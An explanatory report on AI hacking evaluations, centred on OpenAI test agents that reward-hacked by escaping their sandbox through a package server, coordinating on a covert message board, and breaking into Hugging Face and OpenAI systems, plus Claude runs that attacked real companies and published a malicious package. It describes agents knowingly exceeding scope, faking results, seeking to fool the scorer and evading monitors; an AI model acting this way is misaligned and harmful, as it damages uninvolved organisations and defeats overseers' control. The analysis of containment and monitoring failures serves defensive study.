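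Booz Allen, a US consultancy, found a similar weakness in a test network modelled on a factory. Frontier models reached all eight goals Booz Allen set, including taking control of a robotic arm, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). Firewalls and segmentation slowed the models, and one controller at first rejected a stop command, but the models often found another method. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaching the perimeter to acting inside the zone that controls the machinery.

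Segmentation kept the attackers out in the military runs, but the factory had a gateway with open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified, so whoever controlled the gateway could reach all of them. Segmentation gives little protection if a single compromised system is trusted on both sides of the boundary. Many of the models' other moves relied on default passwords and the devices' normal ways of communicating.

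These results suggest that defenders could start by changing default passwords and removing unneeded network connections. These steps would have obstructed the attackers in several of the tests, whichever model was attacking, and would have done more than hardening each product separately. A company also needs a person or automatic system that can disconnect a machine when an alert arrives, because a good network layout may only delay an agent that can keep working for two days.

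### Skill without a motive

AISI's testers told the models to attack, chose the target and goal, and removed the training and filters that might have led to a refusal. When the institute tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, it likewise "explicitly directed" the model to attack. In terms of the four threat models, a range measures the skill available for a delegated attack.

A model could use the same skill in an attack nobody requested, but a high score doesn't make such an attack more or less likely. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy twelve times because that was its task. The runs don't show what it would do if a locked server blocked its work on an ordinary job. A well-aligned model that scored 100% on a range could be less likely to break into systems without permission than a misaligned model with a lower score. AISI uses separate tests to look for unrequested attacks.

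The router error does matter for containing such a model, because a sandbox is also a network that people can misconfigure. AISI and its partners spent five months on Zero Energy, with a security review, and still left an opening that the models used. The institute had blocked internet access and monitored the agents separately to keep them within the test, so the mistake did no harm outside it.

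That August, after several models had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight. He warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. To find out whether a model will attack without being asked, a developer has to give it a task that doesn't require an attack, leave it a way to carry one out, and watch what it does.

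## How OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack programs inside a sandbox. Some of the agents escaped the sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

Three accounts cover most of what happened. OpenAI published a technical report in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records for METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hugging Face described the intrusion from its side in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

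### The test and its one opening

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is told about a flaw in a program and has to exploit it. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block such work in its products, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It relied instead on isolating the agents. Each had its own container, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the others.

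The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's program for fetching packages from outside and storing them for reuse. Many agents used the same copy with the same credentials. Artifactory could reach places the agents couldn't, and it did not hide one user's activity from another.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get.

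### Two months of warnings

On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, leaving a file behind. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing data file left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. OpenAI had given them credentials that allowed this, so they needed no exploit.

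On 13 May an agent that was allowed internet access used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for the same file. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story from September, reports more activity that day than OpenAI's report described. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Researchers who reviewed his evidence thought the agents appeared to be looking for a way in, but saw no sign that they had found one. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event.

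By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around that time, a team inside OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents used a different, previously unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory.

The next day a monitoring tool detected scanning of the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The alert may have looked harmless because hacking tests normally involve scanning.

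The agents kept going until their traffic crashed Artifactory on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created and add-ons that could run commands. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials from new runs and blocked the flaw. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

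OpenAI had repaired the service but had not dealt with the agents' behaviour. Some of the research model's training had taken place while the message board and the route to the internet were open, and rebuilding Artifactory could not undo that.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt Artifactory went online. That day they also set up a new message board, writing messages as folder names. Any agent with permission to install packages could create a folder.

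On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked internet access from there, so the agent went through Artifactory. The same day, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left accessible without a login. This gave them a machine outside OpenAI to work from. Modal says the agents did not breach its own platform.

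The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

Hugging Face's servers process datasets that users upload, so they routinely open files from strangers. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a file that made one of these servers return private settings, including production credentials. Eleven and a half hours later, another agent used a second flaw to run commands on a server. Agents eventually ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, and used credentials they found there to move into other systems. Less than 13 hours after first running code on a worker, they had administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

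The agents also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging. They downloaded four private code repositories and a 731-megabyte private file belonging to CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym. On 13 July they changed code in a private repository and proposed adding the change to the main version, but it never reached production.

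Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The intruders read only five datasets belonging to customers, all apparently connected with the two hacking tests, according to a statement reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

The agents stored some of what they stole in two public Hugging Face repositories. A threat intelligence team reports in SC Media's *Dead drops in public* that it found the repositories and retrieved 510 of the 544 objects in them. These included attack tools and stolen files, largely intact. The uploads covered less than nine hours of the campaign. Anyone else who noticed the repositories in time could also have copied the files, whatever the agents wanted them for.

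### The attack on OpenAI itself

The agents also attacked OpenAI itself. Starting on 9 July, they replaced Artifactory's stored copy of a trusted test program with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run had loaded it. On 13 July, they used another previously unknown flaw to take control of Artifactory and steal the key it uses to sign administrators' credentials.

On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. In a separate run, agents broke out of their container through a published Linux flaw that was still unpatched on OpenAI's machine. Together, the agents took over a cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created connections that may have exposed part of the internal system to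 the internet.

This time an alert led OpenAI to stop the test. The monitoring tool reported unusual activity at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin shutting down the ExploitGym runs until 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read the secrets, gained control of the underlying machine and created a new administrator account. At 17:34 they also solved one of the hacking problems OpenAI had set them.

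OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The activity still matters because a developer's network holds things more valuable than test answers, including model weights. OpenAI does not report that the agents took any weights.

### What the agents could do together

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times. By the end of 13 July, the agents on the board had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

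The attack advanced as different agents made discoveries and shared them. The agent that found the user credentials later worked out how to make the server return its settings. A second agent did the same and posted instructions. The share of the board's active agents that were attacking Hugging Face then rose from about 20% to over 90%. A third agent was the first to run commands on a server, and later assigned work to others. Some agents specialised in particular parts of the network.

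Suppose a break-in requires *k* separate discoveries and each agent has a chance *p* of making any one of them. An agent working alone succeeds with probability *p^k*. If *n* agents share everything they find, only one of them needs to make each discovery, and the group succeeds with probability *(1 − (1 − p)^n)^k*. With three discoveries and a 1% chance of each, the chance that any of 700 isolated agents breaks in is about 0.07%. If the 700 share their discoveries, the chance is 99.7%. These numbers are invented, and they exaggerate the benefit of sharing, because copies of the same model tend to miss the same things. But the calculation shows why isolating agents from one another can matter as much as isolating them from the internet.

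Sharing also let work continue after an agent had stopped. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent directed hundreds of others, and while active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents also wanted to know how the automatic scorer checked their answers. No agent could find this out alone, because its run ended when it submitted an answer, so some left scripts that would report to the board when the scorer arrived. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own task in experiments like this to get information that only the other agents could use.

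The agents sometimes coordinated poorly. They had rules for holding or vetoing a risky action, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and set off an action nobody had wanted. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, though at least one acted on a signature without checking it.

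At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Activity fell, but the remaining agents could still use what the others had found. Late that evening they joined Hugging Face's private network with a key taken the day before, and within two hours they were downloading its source code.

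### How far the investigation reached

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they saw dated from 7 July or later. Their remit did not cover the May warnings, the compromise of OpenAI's network on 19 July, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. They relied on the two companies for much of the technical detail about what happened inside Hugging Face.

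The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. To finish in time, they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught several errors in this analysis, expect that they missed others, and can't rule out that the model misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained results that the attacking agents had faked, though the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

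OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge considering how their report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

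The counts of agents and messages are therefore estimates. The sequence of events is more certain, because the message board and Hugging Face's own logs support it independently of the transcripts. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of the earlier warnings as thoroughly, and Wiedermann-Moeller's findings suggest that the account was incomplete.

### Two companies investigating the same attack

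Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals led it to the compromised machines. By 13 July, Hugging Face had locked the agents out. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but that it did not know whose system it was. It had reported the intrusion to the police.

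Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their cyber safeguards blocked the work because the logs it submitted were full of real attack commands. OpenAI, by contrast, had switched off its safeguards for the attacking agents. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly released model that it could run on its own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. It advises defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack, but does not conclude that companies should drop their safeguards.

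On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. The alert inside OpenAI came two days later and at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked for help cancelling them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the break-in. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this is how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day.

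OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym entirely, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and cut its research containers off from Artifactory. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family, and on 25 July it halted training and use of the model itself.

Schneier compares the incident with the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. Unlike Morris, OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time because they ran on its own computers, but it did not realise they were attacking anyone outside the company. Hugging Face had to end the attack by closing its own systems.

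### Compared with a skilled human team

Schneier (2026) calls the agents' work "really impressive cyberoffense" in *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI’s Cyberattack on Hugging Face*. Elastic, which sells detection software, describes the path as familiar: a malicious upload, then stolen credentials, then lateral movement. Both are right. The agents found several unknown flaws, but a good human team would have recognised every stage of the attack.

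The agents were not unusually fast from one stage to the next. They took hours to get from one server to control of several clusters, longer than the quickest attackers in Palo Alto Networks' cases took to get from entry to theft. But a human team would struggle to match the number of things the agents tried. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, an average of one every 22 seconds over the 108-hour campaign. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 for 11 July alone. Ordinary scripts can send commands faster, but people have to read the results and decide what to try next.

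Most of the agents' actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). So many failures would exhaust a small human team, but agents can try another idea immediately, and each failed attempt gives the defenders more to read.

The agents were probably less discreet than a professional team would have been. They crashed the service they were using as a way out and left their tools in a public repository. But they concealed some traffic by passing it through ordinary web services, including one that takes screenshots of web pages. They sent commands to the compromised machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself.

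The agents also did far less with their access than criminals might have done. They held credentials for production databases and dozens of outside services, but they looked mainly for material about a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. This limited the damage, but Hugging Face can't rely on an attacker who wants money or secrets to behave the same way.

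### Which assumptions failed

Artifactory was part of the sandbox's boundary, but OpenAI treated it as a supporting tool. All the traffic that the network controls blocked elsewhere could go through Artifactory. JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws in it, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Fixing the one that agents had used in June left the others open in July. The router error in the Zero Energy test had a similar effect.

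A second mistake was to assume that agents in separate containers were isolated from each other. They shared credentials and storage, so they could share discoveries. Companies that run many agents on unrelated jobs often give them common tools, and agents may use any place where one can write and another can read to pass messages.

Hugging Face had to process files from strangers, so it could not simply close the opening the agents used. It could limit what an attacker could reach from a compromised server, but the credentials on its workers gave too much access. Some of its users' working credentials were also publicly exposed. The agents had moved through its clusters over a weekend, and Hugging Face said that its improvements meant a serious alert would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

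The agents targeted Hugging Face because they guessed that it held something useful for a test, and they targeted OpenAI because it was running the test. Neither company could therefore have learned much by asking who would want to attack it.

OpenAI's broader conclusion is that defenders should stop assuming a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or follows one path at a time. It says the agents succeeded against "hardened production environments". Outsiders will find that description hard to judge, because Hugging Face had strong detection but also credentials that gave too much access. The conclusion doesn't depend on the description being right, since most companies are probably no better defended.

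OpenAI mostly recommends old defences. It says that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication are "as vital as ever", but that no single control is reliable enough alone. Controls should also be independent, so that one flaw can't defeat several of them. Layering worked as it should on 9 July, when the network controls stopped an agent that had already taken over its virtual machine. But both the sandbox and the network controls let traffic through to Artifactory, so an agent that could exploit Artifactory faced no further barrier. OpenAI now says it puts two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk runs and tests them with its own models.

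OpenAI has also expanded a system that checks the agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody can confirm that now, and an alert alone would not have been enough. Staff received one on 27 June, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

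## Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. Reward hacking is common and rarely hurts anyone outside the test. When OpenAI reviewed these models' training, most of the cheating it found was looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history. In July, the cheating led to a break-in because the agents were skilled, they had tasks they couldn't solve, and their training had already rewarded them for doing things they weren't allowed to do.

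### What counted as cheating

As in a capture-the-flag task, an agent in ExploitGym has to find a hidden flag, but it passes only if it got there by exploiting the flaw named in the task. Another AI agent reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it did (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, *ExploitGym*, 2026).

The designers had good reason to add this judge, because in their own experiments GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but only 120 of them through the named flaw. In most of the other cases, the agent had found an easier flaw nearby while studying the named one. In a few, it decided that the named flaw was useless and searched for a completely different way in. Wang and colleagues see this as an important sign of capability, and it would certainly help a real attacker. In a test that allows only one flaw, it is reward hacking, though a mild kind, because the agent is still attacking the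 program it was told to attack.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the July instructions told each agent to use only the named flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Attacking another company's servers was much further from the task than using a neighbouring flaw.

### Tasks that no model had solved

Many of the agents probably had no honest way to pass. ExploitGym takes its flaws from real software, and some of these flaws may only let an attacker crash a program. After at least seven hours, the agent that started the main message board concluded that its flaw could never yield the flag, because the program threw away the output that the flaw affected. In its first message, it asked other agents for ideas.

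OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as another task (93% ÷ 198 compared with 7% ÷ 700). If OpenAI counted each task once, at most about 15 of the other 700 tasks were discussed there.

A task that no model has solved may still be possible. Wang and colleagues warn in their paper that some tasks may be impossible, but don't say how many. The blogger abstatisticalconsulting asked them by email and reports in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* that they estimate 60 to 70% of the tasks are solvable in the standard set-up. Wijk and colleagues also report that the designers estimate 30 to 40% are impossible. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that no model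 had solved. If these estimates are right, models have given correct answers to at least 70 tasks that have no proper solution.

The designers' estimate may be too high, since they don't have a working exploit for every task to check it against. OpenAI may also have counted flags that models captured through the wrong flaw, as GPT-5.5 did 90 times in the designers' experiments. This is plausible because OpenAI's version of the test left out the judge. If OpenAI did count them, more than 198 of the tasks had no honest solution.

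### What training had rewarded

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader gives full marks to an attempt that broke the rules, training makes the agent more likely to break them again.

OpenAI found cases in the training of the models involved where agents were rewarded for probing outside the bounds of their tasks. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but could send test inputs to the hidden library and compare the results. It found a weakness in the set-up that gave it access to the original, copied the answer and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the practice social media site it was using had no way to set the time. The agent explored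 its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time, and it was also rewarded. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing became more frequent over part of one training run that contributed to the research model.

Impossible tasks make the problem worse. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability *s*, a shortcut works with probability *h*, and the grader catches a share *c* of the shortcuts that work. If the agent has to choose one approach, the shortcut gets more reward on average whenever *h(1 − c) > s*. For example, a shortcut that works 10% of the time and is caught in half of those cases is rewarded in 5% of attempts. An honest attempt does better on a task that the agent can solve honestly 30% of the time. On an impossible task *s* is zero, so training only ever rewards the shortcut. Penalties help only if the grader is good at spotting cheats. Even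 with a penalty as large as the reward, the average reward for a shortcut on an impossible task is positive unless the grader catches at least half of the shortcuts that work.

OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks but can't ensure that every problem has an intended solution in runs of this size. It also says that finding a shortcut is sometimes what a user wants, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

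The research model's agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the message board.

The figure of 47 must reflect some mixture of extra working time and a greater readiness to cheat. An agent that solves its task stops, but one with an impossible task may continue for days, so it has more chances to find the board even if it is no more inclined to cheat. As an invented example, suppose every agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in each hour of work. An agent that finishes in two hours has a 2% chance of finding it, while one that works for 48 hours has a 38% chance, which is 19 times as high because of the extra time alone.

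OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the agents cooperated because they carried this habit over to situations in which they didn't have the tool. In training, an agent would sometimes leave notes for itself in a shared service, and other agents would find them and infer that they weren't alone. The overall rate of such unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat during the training run that OpenAI reviewed, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply.

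This account is reasonable, but most of the evidence for it comes from trends in OpenAI's own records. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical models without the persistence or the collaboration tool and see whether they still behaved this way. Wijk and colleagues did not study how the behaviour arose in training, and they couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. That model's special training can't be the whole explanation, since some agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also joined the attack.

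### Agents that knew the limits

Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. The agents knew that Hugging Face was not part of the test. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

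There is less evidence about what the agents knew than about what they did. The investigators had an AI model search only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended. It found strong evidence that they often understood this, and no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was a legitimate part of its task. This supports a general claim about the group, but it doesn't show that each of the several hundred agents that joined had considered whether the attack was intended.

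Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another found a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to do either, but it kept using stolen credentials. A third had access to someone's email account and suggested on the message board using it to ask a researcher for a private dataset. Another agent, which had found the credentials for the attack, vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and no email was sent.

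The agents often followed their own rules for working together while ignoring the limits set by the people running the test. One agent checked whether the board had prohibited using some newly acquired cloud credentials, found no objection, and took that as permission. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to report and did not look for one.

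Several things could explain why agents went along so readily. They were mostly copies of one model, so an argument that persuaded one was likely to persuade the rest. They had also been trained to cooperate, and may have treated a message from another agent as an instruction. OpenAI now plans to train its models to be more sceptical of messages from unverified channels.

### The answers or the marking scheme

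The published accounts differ on what the agents were trying to find. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which compares the accounts, reports that Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion from its own evidence. Wijk and colleagues think most agents were looking more for information about how the automatic scorer worked.

Part of the evidence for this is the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An AI model labelled the reasons each agent gave, and an agent could give several.

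| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have given both of the top two reasons, so the disagreement is about emphasis. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely and warn that the two motives are hard to separate. An agent might want the record of another agent's attempt for the answer it contained, or to see how the scorer had treated that attempt.

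Other evidence suggests that the agents attacked because of the scorer. Within hours of setting up the main board, they had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without exploiting anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the judge it describes to reject flags obtained this way. At least a fifth of the agents also showed interest in altering the records of their own actions to make their solutions look honest to the judge.

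These agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to get past the judge, but OpenAI was not using it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that any of these agents could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. OpenAI seems to have accepted much of this. According to *Deviant Machines*, it has said that most of the agents already had the correct flag, and it called their efforts "a failed metagame".

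If the agents had known that nobody would check their method, they might have submitted their flags and stopped. They would probably have left Hugging Face alone, and OpenAI would have had high but meaningless scores. The rule against cheating was still a good one, but it failed here because the agents responded to it by looking for a better way to cheat, and they had days to look.

The difference between the two accounts matters for preventing such attacks. If the agents had mainly been looking for answers, keeping the answers off the internet would remove much of their reason to attack. It would do little to stop agents that were trying to understand the scorer, since almost any system might contain a clue about it. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. The first one to run commands on Hugging Face's servers was looking for logs of earlier agents' attempts at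 its task, which might contain new ideas even if every attempt had failed.

### Containment or misalignment

A network security specialist could reasonably call this a failure of containment. OpenAI removed a model's safeguards, told it to hack, and put it in a sandbox with a way out. A laboratory testing dangerous software should assume the software will try to escape. On this view, the agents' reasons are a distraction, because a more secure sandbox would have stopped them regardless of those reasons.

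The argument for calling the attack misalignment is that the agents did not have permission to carry it out. Companies that hire penetration testers agree with them beforehand which systems they may attack. A tester who broke into an unrelated company to improve the results would not be excused because that company's security was weak. The agents had a similar limit, and many of them recognised it. OpenAI itself describes the incident as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario", and blames it on impossible tasks, persistence and the influence of messages from other agents.

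This combination was less surprising than the description implies. The ExploitGym paper had warned about impossible tasks in May, and two of its authors worked at OpenAI. Persistence was a goal of the research model's training, and weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents using a message board.

If the sandbox had been just as weak but the agents had stayed within their instructions, an agent with an impossible task would have said so and stopped. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended their attempts early after judging that the flaw was unusable. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on a task and succeeded on 7 tasks, while Claude Mythos Preview spent an average of 102 minutes and succeeded on 157. Stopping early is easy for a model that gives up on hard problems, but OpenAI needs one that works on them for days and still stops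 when the only way left to get a good score breaks the rules.

Hugging Face would have been safe in July with such agents, but the flaws in Artifactory would have remained for the next worse-behaved model to exploit.

If the agents had been just as willing to cheat but less skilled, they would have tried to escape and mostly failed, like the agent that tried to reach the internet through Artifactory on 8 May. Lower skill would not have prevented the first message board or the use of the Hugging Face credential that an agent found exposed on the internet in May, because neither needed an exploit. But it would have made a break-in on the scale of July's very unlikely.

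Stronger containment would also have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would still have spent days trying to fool the scorer, and OpenAI would still have had a model that had learned to do so in training. Containment is most useful during a test, when the developer can cut off nearly all of an agent's access. But customers want agents that can use the internet, read their files and log in to their accounts, and an agent with that much access can do harm without escaping.

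The attack needed both failures, so fixing either would probably have prevented it. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) divides the incident into five stages. An agent adopts a shortcut, gets past containment, obtains access it can use, persists long enough to act, and avoids detection until it has affected something outside. Most reward hacking ends at the first stage. Better alignment mainly reduces the number of agents that start, while containment and monitoring reduce the number that reach the last stage.

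For the test, containment was the more serious failure. OpenAI was running the test to find out what a model could do, so it could not yet count on the model to behave. It could not rely on its cyber safeguards instead, because they would have blocked the test. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, the model made no progress towards an exploit on any task. Alignment matters more for agents that people use in their work, because those agents need access to be useful.

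An agent's environment also affects whether it begins to behave this way. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step of the incident. Agents that could not finish a task asked for help on a message board that nobody had assigned to them, but in one variant of the set-up none of 70 agents posted there. This suggests that a developer can reduce the behaviour by changing what agents see, without retraining the model, though it does not show whether the same agents would have gone on to attack a company.

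### A hundredfold reduction

OpenAI reports a much larger effect of this kind. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It says the harness and standing instructions from its public products can reduce that rate more than 100-fold, compared with the simpler instructions it uses in research. The product instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

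If the result holds up, much of the behaviour depends on instructions that OpenAI could have included in July, and customers faced less risk from these models than the incident suggests. But OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated them. OpenAI designed the test, ran it on its own models and reported the result in its own defence. It does not give the number of runs or the rate before the reduction, and says only that the tendency "can" fall this far. It attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT harness in one passage of its report and to the Codex harness in another.

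Even a true hundredfold reduction might not be enough when a developer runs many agents. Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, each with a 3.5% chance of attacking an outside system, so that about 700 attacked. If the chance fell to 0.035%, the expected number would be seven, and the probability that at least one agent attacked would still be 99.9%. Seven agents would probably get less far than 700 because they would have fewer discoveries to share, but a single agent found the credentials that made it possible to break into Hugging Face.

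A developer therefore also needs a way to stop the few agents that misbehave. OpenAI offers customers a second model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen and can block them or ask the user. In another preliminary experiment, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested from the July attack. That is encouraging, though an agent may still succeed if the reviewer misses even one dangerous action.

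### Why nobody at Hugging Face could have seen it coming

The search for credentials that led to the July break-in began on 9 July, when the agent that had started the message board noticed that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, the similar hacking test. The agent thought these attempts might contain something useful and asked whether anyone had credentials. The dataset was a much more obscure target than those Hugging Face could have expected, such as customers' private models that thieves might want or public models that spies might tamper with.

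Most companies would consider such a dataset a low priority to protect. It mattered to the agents only because of their task that week. In May, an agent had searched the same website because its task required a missing file about proteins. A different task could have led agents to a university or a software supplier, which would have had no more reason than Hugging Face to expect them.

The usual deterrents would not have helped either. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automatic checks, but only rarely about whether people would catch them. Some were willing to sacrifice their own task to help the others, and one got permission for such an experiment on condition that it accepted "permadeath". The agents did take the penalty of failing the test seriously, and trying to avoid it led them to Hugging Face.

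The threat of a lawsuit or a fine could have given OpenAI a reason to build a better sandbox or stop the tests sooner. OpenAI was also the only company with any warning that Hugging Face might be a target. Its agents had already used Hugging Face credentials in May, and on 8 July, three days before the break-in, they were asking on the message board for test material hosted on Hugging Face.

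## Unrequested attacks by other models in tests and in use

Two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three organisations whose systems Claude had entered without permission. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the three cases. By then, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

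OpenAI's agents had to exploit a previously unknown flaw to get out of their sandbox, but Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the capture-the-flag tasks used in the tests. The instructions told Claude that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, and they set no limit on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic had also turned off the classifiers and monitoring it uses for customers, though the models still had their safety training.

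### Four cases at Anthropic

Claude Opus 4.7 was given the task of attacking a fictional company, but a real company had a website under the same name. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company on the internet and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.

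Claude Mythos 5 attacked through a software supply chain, which means planting malicious code in software that others install, as the NotPetya attackers did with M.E.Doc. The simulated company's instructions for new developers named a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to open an account and thought it needed a phone number to get the address, so it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to buy a number with payment credentials. It eventually got an account another way and published the package, which was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that machine to get into the company's database.

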